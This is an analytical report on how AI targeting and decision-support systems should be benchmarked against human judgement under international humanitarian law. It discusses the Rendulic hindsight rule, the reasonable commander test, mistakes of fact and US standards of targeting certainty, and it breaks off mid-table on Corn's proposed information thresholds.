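# What performance benchmark AI decision systems should meet relative to human judgement

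## The question, the systems and the rules of war

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out possible targets in drone video and satellite images, to rank those targets, and in some cases to attack them. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to these attacks as it does to any other. A state that wants to rely on an AI decision system, meaning one that makes or recommends a decision to attack, needs a standard for judging whether it is good enough. Human performance is the obvious standard, but there are two ways to judge a person who decides on an attack, and they do not always give the same result.

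Engineers can test an AI system and a trained crew on the same images and find that the system makes fewer mistakes. An investigator who examines an attack asks instead whether the decision was reasonable, judging it against what a reasonable commander, an imagined competent and honest officer, would have done in the same position. The outcome doesn't settle that question, since a careful commander may kill civilians because the intelligence was wrong, and a reckless one may hit a lawful target by luck. Nor does an error rate, which describes many decisions, while the legal question concerns one decision and the information behind it. A system with an excellent average may still flag as a target a vehicle that any attentive person would have recognised as a school bus.

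In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the raid, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance images with AI, detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software was better than the human observers at detecting the vehicle, but detection did not establish whether the men inside were lawful targets. Any verdict on the commander would depend on what else the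 commander knew that night.

States disagree about how much weight the law gives to human judgement in itself. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out two readings. On the first, the law is concerned with effects, so a military may combine people and machines however it likes as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to evaluate and judge. Measured performance could go far towards showing that a system's use is lawful under the first reading, but under the second no error rate would be low enough by itself.

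The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds the second view. People must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that determination to a machine, according to its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. The ICRC's opinion carries weight with governments but does not bind them. Boulanin and colleagues found that existing law gives no general answer on how much human involvement it requires.

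### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on an official definition, but the ICRC and several governments use similar wording. The weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and software compares the measurements with a target profile, a general description of the kind of object to attack. A match triggers the strike. The person who switched the weapon on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. None of this requires AI, since a landmine works the same way in a crude form.

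Israel's Harpy, which is in service, is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target. It has been able to detect and strike radar transmitters by itself since the 1990s, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. The ICRC reports that militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human supervisor who can intervene, though it also sees these limits loosening.

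A Swedish trial in January 2026 went further. A small drone found several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it without the standby pilot stepping in. People had set the mission, and Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. The trial showed what a small onboard model can do, but one flight is not enough to establish an error rate.

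A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or assesses targets for a person who then decides. The best-known one in use is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir built. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) explains that it gathers feeds from drones, satellites, radar and text into a single display, while separate computer-vision algorithms search the images for objects. Pentagon officials said it had more than 100,000 users and had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, during the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

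These figures cover scale and speed, but there is little public evidence about how many of the targets were the right ones. Shabibi looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. But the military keeps secret how many of its strikes the algorithms supported, so comparing strikes before and after Maven's arrival cannot isolate the software's effect.

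An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). A benchmark for an autonomous weapon can therefore concentrate on the machine's own errors in its expected surroundings, but a benchmark for a decision-support system has to cover the person and the software working together.

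In practice, the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can move. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target alone. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that the category depends on how a force configures and uses a system as well as on its design. They also warn that a decision-support system can in effect become an autonomous weapon if its operators approve whatever it recommends. Speed and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, make this more likely. A test result from one mode should therefore not be assumed to apply to the other.

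### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules govern the decision to attack. Their main written source is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objects. Article 48 contains the basic rule, Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting, and Article 52 covers objects. Under Article 52(2), an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, whereas a hotel may meet it only while troops are sleeping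 there. Under Articles 50(1) and 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian, and that a building such as a house or a school is not in military use.

Distinction is the rule closest to a sorting task with right and wrong answers, so test results seem especially relevant to it. But the right answer can change within the hour. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle an army uses to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military object only during that use. For such reasons, the ICRC holds that the legal categories "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

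Proportionality is the rule against attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the anticipated military advantage. It appears in Article 51(5)(b), which classifies such attacks as indiscriminate, and again in Article 57. An attack that kills civilians can still be lawful under this rule. The commander must weigh civilian harm against military advantage before either is known, and the treaty gives no common scale for comparing them.

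Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and they must refrain from disproportionate attacks. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that puts civilians in least danger.

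The first of these duties, target verification, means checking that the person or object to be attacked is a lawful target. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. Precautions concern what people do before and during an attack, so a commander can breach Article 57 by skipping an easy check even when the target turns out to be an enemy position. A tally of correct and incorrect strikes would count that strike as a success.

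Not every military power has joined the treaty. As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The core of the three rules also applies to these states through customary international law, the rules states follow because they regard them as legally binding. The ICRC's list of customary rules includes distinction (Rules 1 and 7), proportionality (Rule 14) and precautions (Rules 15 to 21). The United States and Israel accept the three basic rules as custom, but not every detail of the Protocol's wording.

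Article 36 also matters to anyone who has to approve a system, because it requires a weapons review, a legal check of a new weapon or method of warfare before use. Autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but Blanchard and Bruun note that it is less settled whether decision-support systems do. The ICRC considers a review necessary when such software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

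### Counting mistakes

Detection systems can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, wrongly flags a civilian person or object as a target, which exposes civilians to attack. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to flag a lawful target, which leaves an enemy weapon in action that may kill soldiers or the civilians it is aimed at. Reducing one error usually increases the other, because a system that flags only what it scores as near-certain will raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets.

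The two errors are normally expressed as the share of civilian objects that the system flags and the share of real targets that it overlooks. Neither of these error rates reflects the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system looks at. The base rate may be high for a column of vehicles leaving a military depot and tiny for the traffic on a motorway, so the same detector with the same error rates can serve a commander well at the depot and badly on the motorway.

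To compare a system with people, testers also need a human baseline, which is people's measured performance on the same task under the same conditions. A benchmark can then require the system to approximate the baseline, with some shortfall allowed; to match it, by doing at least as well; or to exceed it by a margin fixed before the test.

In a hypothetical case, an area holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers and 980 are civilian lorries. An AI decision system and a trained crew each examine all of them under the same conditions.

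| Vehicles | Number in the area | System flags | Crew flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket launchers | 20 | 95% | 90% |
| Civilian lorries | 980 | 1% | 2% |

The system does better in both rows, with fewer misses and fewer false alarms. How far a commander could trust any single flag also depends on the base rate.

The case is also legally easy. A rocket launcher is a military object by nature, so each vehicle has a fixed status and an evaluator can mark every flag right or wrong. If the enemy instead moved its soldiers in ordinary utility trucks, an evaluator would have to know who was in each truck and what it was being used for to judge whether a flag was a mistake. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike such trucks could easily be triggered by similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

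## How the law judges a commander's mistakes

Suppose a commander orders a strike on a utility truck, believing it carries enemy soldiers, but it is full of families leaving the area. Under the reasonable commander test, that mistake alone does not make the attack unlawful, because investigators and judges consider only the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers call this the hindsight rule, or the Rendulic rule, after a German general whose trial at Nuremberg produced its best-known statement.

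### The destruction of Finnmark

Lothar Rendulic commanded Germany's 20th Mountain Army in northern Finland in 1944. On 3 September Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and demanded that German troops leave within fourteen days, an impossible deadline. Two of Rendulic's corps had to fight their way to Norway over about 1,000 kilometres of poor roads, while Soviet troops attacked his third corps on the Arctic coast. In mid-October Berlin recalled his four best divisions, which cut the army roughly in half.

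At the end of October, on orders from the high command, Rendulic told his units to clear and destroy Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province. They removed the inhabitants, apart from those who evaded them, and wrecked houses, bridges, roads and ports, both inland and along the coast. Rendulic argued that he had to do this because he expected superior Soviet forces to pursue him, but they never did so on the scale he said he had feared.

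A US military tribunal tried him with other German generals in the Hostage case, so called because most of it concerned the killing of hostages and reprisal prisoners. The judges assessed the destruction in Finnmark under Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it. In their judgment of February 1948, reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), they conceded that the facts could well show in hindsight that no such necessity had existed, but held that they had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

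The judges then reviewed what Rendulic had known. The Soviet army had excellent troops, could attack by two or three land routes, and had ships that could land men behind his lines. He had little information about its intentions, and the cold and the short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. Gun emplacements and foxholes still visible in Finnmark supported his claim that he had expected an attack. The judges concluded that he could honestly have thought the destruction urgently necessary, and that he may have judged wrongly but had committed no crime. They acquitted him on this charge and convicted him on others, including the murder of civilians.

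The judges' reasoning contains two different tests. In one passage they asked whether Rendulic had stayed "within the limits of honest judgment", which sounds like a test of sincerity alone. In another they required facts that would justify the action after consideration of "all the factors and existing possibilities", a test that a sincere but foolish general could fail. Later law has kept both requirements, so a commander's belief must be both honest and reasonable.

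Historians have been more critical of the judges' view of the facts. Bones and Hatlehol (2024), in *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, point out that 500 days earlier the International Military Tribunal had found Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, guilty over the same events. They argue that the American judges did not consider all the available information. The trial record also gives grounds for doubt. In a transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project, an officer who had served under Rendulic agreed that the order was partly political, though he maintained that the staff had thought it a military necessity. A general who had advanced behind the German retreat testified that the two armies last made contact on 6 November, when patrols clashed, but the devastation went on until February 1945, according to *Occupied Norway 1940–1945*, a historical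 chapter on the case.

Those dates show a limit of the hindsight rule that the tribunal did not explore. The rule protects a decision based on what the commander knew that day, but it gives much less protection to a commander who continues for months as the reason for the decision disappears. The modern duty to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military follows the same logic, because a commander who receives new information must decide again.

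### The test in its modern form

The test that courts and lawyers now mostly quote comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), a trial judgment of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, and the tribunal convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. The judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's place, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. If so, the attack was disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

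Because the imagined person stands where the commander stood, a prosecutor cannot rely on facts that emerged later. That person is also well informed and uses the information sensibly, so a commander cannot use unread reports as an excuse. The actual death toll does not decide the matter. In one of the shelling incidents, an attack on a football match, half of the victims were soldiers. According to the ICTY's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges still found that anyone planning the attack would clearly have expected excessive civilian harm.

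The judges used a parallel test for distinction. Nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and on the information available, that the person is a combatant. Clothing, activity, age and sex are among the signs that may count. The judges did not quantify how strong the belief must be.

Several states also declared the hindsight rule when they joined Additional Protocol I. The Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank collects their statements in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Germany declared in 1991 that a decision must be judged on all the information available to the person responsible, "not on the basis of hindsight", and the Galić judges cited that declaration. Australia, Algeria and Egypt made similar statements. The United States is not a party to the protocol but applies the same rule in its Law of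 War Manual.

The declarations differ on which information counts. Austria refers to information "actually available" when the commander decided, and Canada to information "reasonably available". Belgium adds that the information must be what the commander could feasibly have obtained. For example, a commander might strike a road without asking a neighbouring unit, which has logged a call about refugees there. Read literally, Austria's wording might not count the call against the commander, while Belgium's would if one radio message could have obtained it. The difference is smaller in practice because the Protocol separately requires every party to do everything feasible to verify a target. An investigator should therefore use the hindsight rule to exclude only later knowledge, and still ask what the commander could have learned beforehand.

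### Which commander is the reasonable one?

The phrase "reasonable military commander" does not appear in the Protocol. It owes much of its wide use to a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor, although *Empathy at War* (2024), a chapter on the test, traces it back at least to the 1970s. The committee reported in 2000 that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury. It proposed settling the difference by asking how a reasonable military commander would weigh them.

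Henderson and Reece (2018) explain in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law* that the duty to respect proportionality falls on everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, whatever their rank. The "reasonable commander" is the standard for judging their decisions, so a junior officer who calls in a strike must meet it too.

The standard is objective, so a commander's own opinion of a decision does not settle whether it was lawful. The commander is compared with someone who has military training and faces the same situation with the same information. Judges can therefore take account of darkness, enemy fire, limited time and a blurred drone picture, but they make no allowance for the commander's rashness, prejudice or indifference to the lives of foreign civilians. A commander who sincerely believes that enemy civilians count for nothing is still measured against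 an officer who gives their lives proper weight.

What judges can expect of a commander depends on the situation. Corn (2018), a former senior US Army lawyer, contrasts planned attacks with decisions made during a ground battle in *Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities*. A headquarters with several days and a legal adviser can study a building in detail. A platoon leader under fire from the same building has seconds, and may reasonably act on less information. Both must take the precautions feasible for them.

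### Unlawful attacks and war crimes

An acquittal does not show that an attack was lawful. The law of war binds states and their forces, but to convict an individual, prosecutors have to prove more than a breach of its rules.

Proportionality shows the difference most clearly. The Protocol forbids any attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to launch an attack in the knowledge that the harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" advantage. The words "clearly" and "overall" keep the closest cases out of the criminal court. A footnote in the court's Elements of Crimes, which set out what a prosecutor must prove, adds that the commander must personally have made the value judgement and that judges must evaluate it on the information the commander had. A commander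 who knew the expected death toll but sincerely thought it acceptable might escape conviction for an attack that breached the Protocol.

For attacks aimed at civilians, the Galić judges required the attacker to have acted "wilfully". This included recklessness, where an attacker accepts the possibility of hitting civilians and goes ahead, but not mere negligence. However, they also wrote in the same judgment that the prosecution must show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status, and "should have been aware", which the tribunal's summary omits, looks like a negligence test.

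The ICC appears to demand more for a conviction. Its Rome Statute refers to intentionally directing attacks against civilians, and a mistaken attacker may lack that intention however foolish the mistake. In a discussion below Opinio Juris' *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014), a post about the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine, a contributor explained that even an unreasonable mistake of fact defeats a charge that requires intent, and that the mistake has to be reasonable only when the crime can be committed by negligence. National law may reach further, and the same discussion raised the possibility of a Dutch prosecution for recklessness. Mateusz Piątkowski, writing about mistakes of fact and the Rendulic case, observes that the final text of the Rome Statute does not include wilful blindness, the idea that people who deliberately avoid learning a fact are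 as guilty as if they had known it.

War-crimes acquittals are therefore a poor guide for setting an AI decision system's benchmark. They show how badly a person can decide without being convicted, which is a lower standard than the rules a weapons reviewer has to apply.

### Three kinds of error

Commanders can get the facts wrong despite proper checks, get them wrong because they failed to check, or know the facts and weigh them badly. The law treats these errors differently even when they cause the same deaths.

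| Error | Did the attack breach the law of war? | Could it be a war crime? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable mistake: the facts were wrong, but the commander believed them honestly and on good grounds | Generally not by the commander; lawyers dispute whether the state is still responsible | No |
| Careless mistake: the commander could feasibly have found out the truth and did not | Yes, at least of the duty to take precautions | Not for ordinary negligence; for recklessness at the ICTY, with a stricter test of intent at the ICC |
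| Bad weighing: the commander knew the facts but accepted excessive civilian harm | Yes, if a reasonable commander would have expected the harm to be excessive | Only if the excess was clear and the commander had the required knowledge |

Observers can disagree about which row a strike belongs in. In 1991 US aircraft bombed a bunker in Baghdad that civilians were using as a shelter, and killed more than two hundred of them. Corn treats this as a reasonable mistake, because the planners had assessed the bunker as a valid target that would not put civilians at unjustified risk. Human Rights Watch argued at the time that the United States had known the building was previously a civil defence shelter and should have given a warning. Resolving the disagreement depends on what the planners knew about the building and what they did to update that knowledge, not on the death toll.

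Carelessness is easier to recognise in the attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. The charity had given the US military the hospital's coordinates before a US aircraft fired on it. The crew did not know that the building was a hospital, and investigators found a chain of human and technical failures. *Mistakes in War* (2024) recounts that the military disciplined sixteen people, called the attack a "tragic accident" and concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Its own investigation nevertheless found that some of those involved had failed to comply with the law of war. The military had the right information but did not get it to the crew, so an inquiry into the crew alone would have missed most of what went wrong.

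The Hostage judges held that a general in charge of occupied territory must demand further reports when those he receives are inadequate, and that one who fails to do so is "in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". They were discussing the killing of civilians under German occupation, not the choice of targets, but the principle closely fits the duty to verify targets. It also prevents commanders from using the Rendulic ruling to excuse mistakes caused by their own failure to seek information.

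Errors in weighing civilian harm against military gain are the hardest for a court to establish, because the commander and the critic may agree on every fact. In 1993 Bosnian Croat forces destroyed the Old Bridge at Mostar, which the Bosnian army was using to supply its front line. In the *Prlić* case, a majority of the ICTY trial judges accepted that military necessity may have justified this, but held that the effect on the town's Muslim civilians was disproportionate. Henderson and Reece think the judges were wrong. They argue that only expected deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects count, so the judges should not have considered the psychological effect of losing the bridge. They also object that the judges never linked the worsening shortage of food and medicine to expected deaths, and never properly compared the harm with a military gain they had described as large. The appeal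 judges ruled that destroying a military target was not wanton destruction, and did not decide whether the attack was proportionate.

A benchmark for target identification can show whether a machine or a person got a fact wrong, and perhaps whether better checking would have corrected it, but not whether destroying this bridge was worth the harm to the town.

### Does a reasonable mistake free the state?

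An individual who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is not guilty of a war crime. A state is responsible for breaches of the law by its armed forces even when no soldier has committed a crime, so its duty to make reparation to the victims' relatives depends on whether a reasonable mistake counts as a breach.

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argued in a series of posts in 2020 that a state generally does not breach the law of war when its forces attack a target they honestly and reasonably, but wrongly, believe to be military. On this view, the rules tell people how to act on what they can know, so an attacker who makes such a mistake has still followed them. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) takes the same position on the law of war, provided that the mistake was objectively reasonable. It considers the matter unsettled where a state claims to have acted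 in self-defence, because states have not treated such mistakes consistently.

Critics of this view note that Articles 51 and 52 forbid making civilians or civilian objects the object of attack, and contain no exception for an attacker who mistook them for lawful targets. They argue that a reasonable mistake may excuse the commander, but that the state has still attacked civilians and should repair the harm. This argument is strongest for distinction and weaker for proportionality and precautions, because those two rules already refer to what the attacker expected and what was feasible. A commander who took every feasible precaution and reasonably expected little civilian harm has complied with both, even if many civilians died.

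Milanovic and his colleague Sangeeta Shah submitted a brief on a related question to the European Court of Human Rights (University of Nottingham, *HRLC intervenes in ECtHR Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*). It dealt with the shooting down of the airliner MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 and with how a mistake of fact affects the right to life. In July 2025 the Court held Russia responsible, even though it thought that those who fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. But the Court was applying a human rights treaty, so its ruling does not settle how a careful mistake is judged under the Protocol.

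The law of war was unclear about the effect of mistakes before AI, and Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, blames any difficulty over responsibility for autonomous weapons on that uncertainty. She maintains that a state always remains responsible for what such weapons do, through the commander who must authorise their use lawfully. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) likewise disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, must always leave nobody accountable. A state that fields an AI decision system would be unwise to assume it will escape responsibility for reasonable mistakes. If the critics are right, it will be responsible for each civilian the system attacks, even if the system errs less often than any human crew.

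### Do commanders judge themselves?

A sceptic could say that the reasonable commander test lets the military judge itself, because it measures officers against an imagined officer who shares their profession's training, habits and sense of what a target is worth. *Empathy at War* gives this objection some support. It argues that the test invites whoever applies it to see the situation from the commander's side, which makes it crucial whose views and interests enter the assessment. Someone imagining the officer's position can easily leave out the civilians on the ground and their view of the attack.

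The commander never applies the test. The generals in the Hostage case had treated military necessity as a matter for them to determine, and as a complete justification. The judges rejected this and held that the rules must be followed even if this loses a battle or a war. The court, not Rendulic, therefore had to decide whether his picture of the situation could support his decision. Rendulic later complained of having to justify himself to people who, by their own admission, had not "the slightest idea of war".

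Access to evidence is a more serious weakness. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, notes that outsiders often lack the internal targeting data that the legal answer depends on, so they tend to judge attacks by their visible effects. The military has the data but may lack other facts, and Townley cites criticism that US investigators rarely interviewed witnesses or victims of air strikes. The force that carried out a strike is often the only body able to apply the test properly, and it has an interest in the result. Hathaway (2024), in *'Mistakes' in War*, a lecture on the US military's own civilian casualty assessments, argues that mistakes that harm civilians are far more common than officials acknowledge, and that some are the predictable result of a system that does too little to learn from them. It is hard to defend an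 error as reasonable when an armed force has made it repeatedly and could have prevented it, even if it surprised each commander.

### What outcomes leave out

Courts may be tempted to judge a commander by results when evidence is scarce. The ICTY attempted this with a numerical standard in the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina over the shelling of towns during a 1995 offensive. The trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as unlawful attacks. According to Townley, they inferred criminal intent from the 4.5 per cent of attacks that failed this test. The appeal judges rejected the standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not tied the 200 metres to any evidence about how accurate the guns were.

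That ruling leaves open whether a margin backed by good evidence could be used. Corn is more sceptical because he believes attack decisions involve too many variables for any fixed test. He also warns that judging commanders by effects would reward an enemy for placing weapons among civilians, since every death would count against the attacker. Commanders might also stop spending time on precautions that earned them no credit.

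An attack's results still matter as evidence. The Galić judges accepted that an apparently disproportionate attack may support the inference that civilians were the real target. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes, lists facts that help rule out an accident: a single shot that hit the victim directly, no soldiers or military objects nearby, and no fighting in the area at the time. A court can infer what an attacker knew or intended from a pattern of such facts, even when no document records it.

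Suppose two officers each strike a utility truck and kill a family of five. The first had watched soldiers climb into the truck and asked for a second drone to confirm it, but the soldiers got out and the family got in while a building blocked both cameras. The second fired on the truck's outline alone, though a drone was free to take a closer look. Both strikes count equally as false alarms, but a court would probably clear the first officer and find that the second had breached the duty to verify the target. If radio messages showed that the second officer had suspected there were civilians aboard and fired anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the strike was a war crime.

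## How certain a commander must be before an attack

A commander who has made every feasible check will often still be unsure about a target. Additional Protocol I contains two rules for that situation, but neither gives the required certainty as a percentage, and no other treaty does. Governments, armed forces and scholars use phrases such as "reasonable certainty", but they disagree about how much doubt an attacker may accept.

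### What the Protocol requires in case of doubt

Articles 50(1) and 52(3) require an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and that a normally civilian object is not in military use. Article 52(3) gives places of worship, homes and schools as examples of such objects. An ordinary delivery lorry is probably one too, though the article does not mention lorries.

Neither article defines doubt. Taken literally, they would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, which would rule out most attacks in a real war. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol comes close to that reading, accepting an attack on a civilian building near the front only if it is "certain" that the building holds enemy combatants or military objects. Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, objects that the commentary never indicates how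 much information a commander needs to be certain.

The United Kingdom took a looser view when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. It declared that Article 50(1) applies only to substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that the article does not override commanders' duty to protect their own troops. This reading is easier to follow in combat, but it shifts some of the risk onto civilians, and "substantial" is no more precise than "certain".

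Before relying on either reading, a commander has to make every check that time, equipment and danger allow. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual gives examples, such as comparing the location with no-strike lists, sending a drone for a closer look, and reviewing approved targets at intervals in case the enemy has moved out. Those reviews matter because a well-founded belief can become false within days. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017 and concluded, in a passage quoted by Just Security, that many of the civilian deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence.

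### The American position on presuming civilian status

Articles 50(1) and 52(3) do not bind the United States as treaty rules, and for years its military denied that they were customary law. The Manual's first edition, in 2015, rejected any legal presumption of civilian status on the grounds that it might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military objects away from civilians. Academics and politicians severely criticised this position, and many argued that states widely recognise the presumption as customary law.

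On 31 July 2023 the Department reversed its position, and *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a report in the American Journal of International Law, sets out the new text. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. But commanders who have taken feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they honestly believe that the target is a military objective and base that belief on more than speculation. The Manual's example of speculation is treating someone as a target merely because he is a man of military age. The Manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof".

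Dunlap (2023), in *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, argued that the change could endanger both groups. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer who had advised US commanders complained that the Manual does not specify how much certainty overcomes the presumption of civilian status. Some doubt almost always exists in targeting, so an adviser who tells a commander to apply the presumption ought to be able to explain when it no longer holds. The revision also kept the requirement to take "feasible precautions", although two members of Congress had complained in February 2023 that the Manual did not require "all feasible precautions". Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, warned of confusion over how to implement the changes.

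The lawyer's complaint is fair, but the problem predates the 2023 revision. Commanders already needed a reasonable belief, and nobody had given them a figure for how certain that belief had to be. The revision sets the starting point for a commander's reasoning, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be to justify an attack.

The Department does not appear to have revised this part of the Manual in 2025 or 2026. During the 2026 campaign, the New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* quoted the Manual's duty to verify targets as current. The institutions that support the rule have changed much more. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that US forces have killed hundreds of non-combatants since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted the Pentagon's programme for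 reducing civilian harm, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

Troops rarely work from the Manual. They follow rules of engagement, the orders that tell them when, where, how and against whom they may use force. Hegseth complained in March 2026 about "stupid rules of engagement", and Human Rights Watch (2026) replied that such rules must always comply with the law of war. The rules can be stricter than the law. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) explains that they also put legal ideas into working terms, for example by defining what counts as "positive identification" of a target.

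The rules that US ground forces carried into Iraq in 2003 defined positive identification as a "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military target. "Near certainty" became prominent a decade later, in a presidential policy on strikes against terrorism suspects outside areas of active hostilities. That standard covered harm to bystanders as well as the target's identity.

| Phrase | Who used it, and when | What they had to be certain of |
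| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable certainty | US ground forces in Iraq, 2003 | That the proposed target was a legitimate military target |
| Near certainty | Obama administration, from May 2013, outside areas of active hostilities | That a lawful target was present, and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants |
| Near certainty, with exceptions | First Trump administration, from 2017, for counter-terrorism strikes | That the strike would not kill or injure civilians |
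| Near certainty | Biden administration, from October 2022, for counter-terrorism strikes | That a lawful target was present, and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants |

The exceptions under Trump could be large. Officials told reporters in 2021 that the plans for some countries had required "near certainty" for women and children but only "reasonable certainty" for adult men. According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), Trump rescinded Biden's policy on 30 January 2025 and restored his own first-term rules. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* reports that a directive in early 2025 loosened oversight of air strikes and let US forces target a wider range of people.

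Near certainty is the stricter phrase, but the published rules give no percentage for either phrase. The law of war does not require near certainty for every attack, and the Manual notes that policymakers may choose identification standards higher than the law's. A weapons reviewer who adopts near certainty as a benchmark is therefore relying on a policy that a president can withdraw in a day, while the legal duties to verify targets and respect distinction continue.

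### How scholars would set the threshold

Corn thinks the lack of a standard makes legal review arbitrary, because each investigator relies on a personal sense of how much information is enough. His example is the trial of General Ante Gotovina. The judges wrote hundreds of pages about the shelling of the town of Knin, but never discussed how much information Gotovina needed before treating a building as a target.

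Corn borrows his solution, which he calls a "quantum of information", from the US law on police searches. An officer needs less evidence to pat down a suspect's coat than to search a house, because a mistaken pat-down does less harm. Corn would likewise require more information when the presumption that a target is civilian is stronger and a mistake would be more serious.

| Proposed target | Corn's standard | What the commander needs |
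| --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy troops, equipment or facilities, with few civilians nearby | Reasonable suspicion | Some concrete fact, interpreted with military experience |
| Property or a place that is normally civilian | Probable cause | A fair probability of military use, not necessarily above 50% |
| An apparent civilian in a combat zone | Preponderance of the evidence | Information that the person is more likely than not taking a direct part in hostilities |
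| An apparent civilian outside the conflict area | Clear and convincing evidence | Information that makes membership of an enemy force the only clearly established conclusion |

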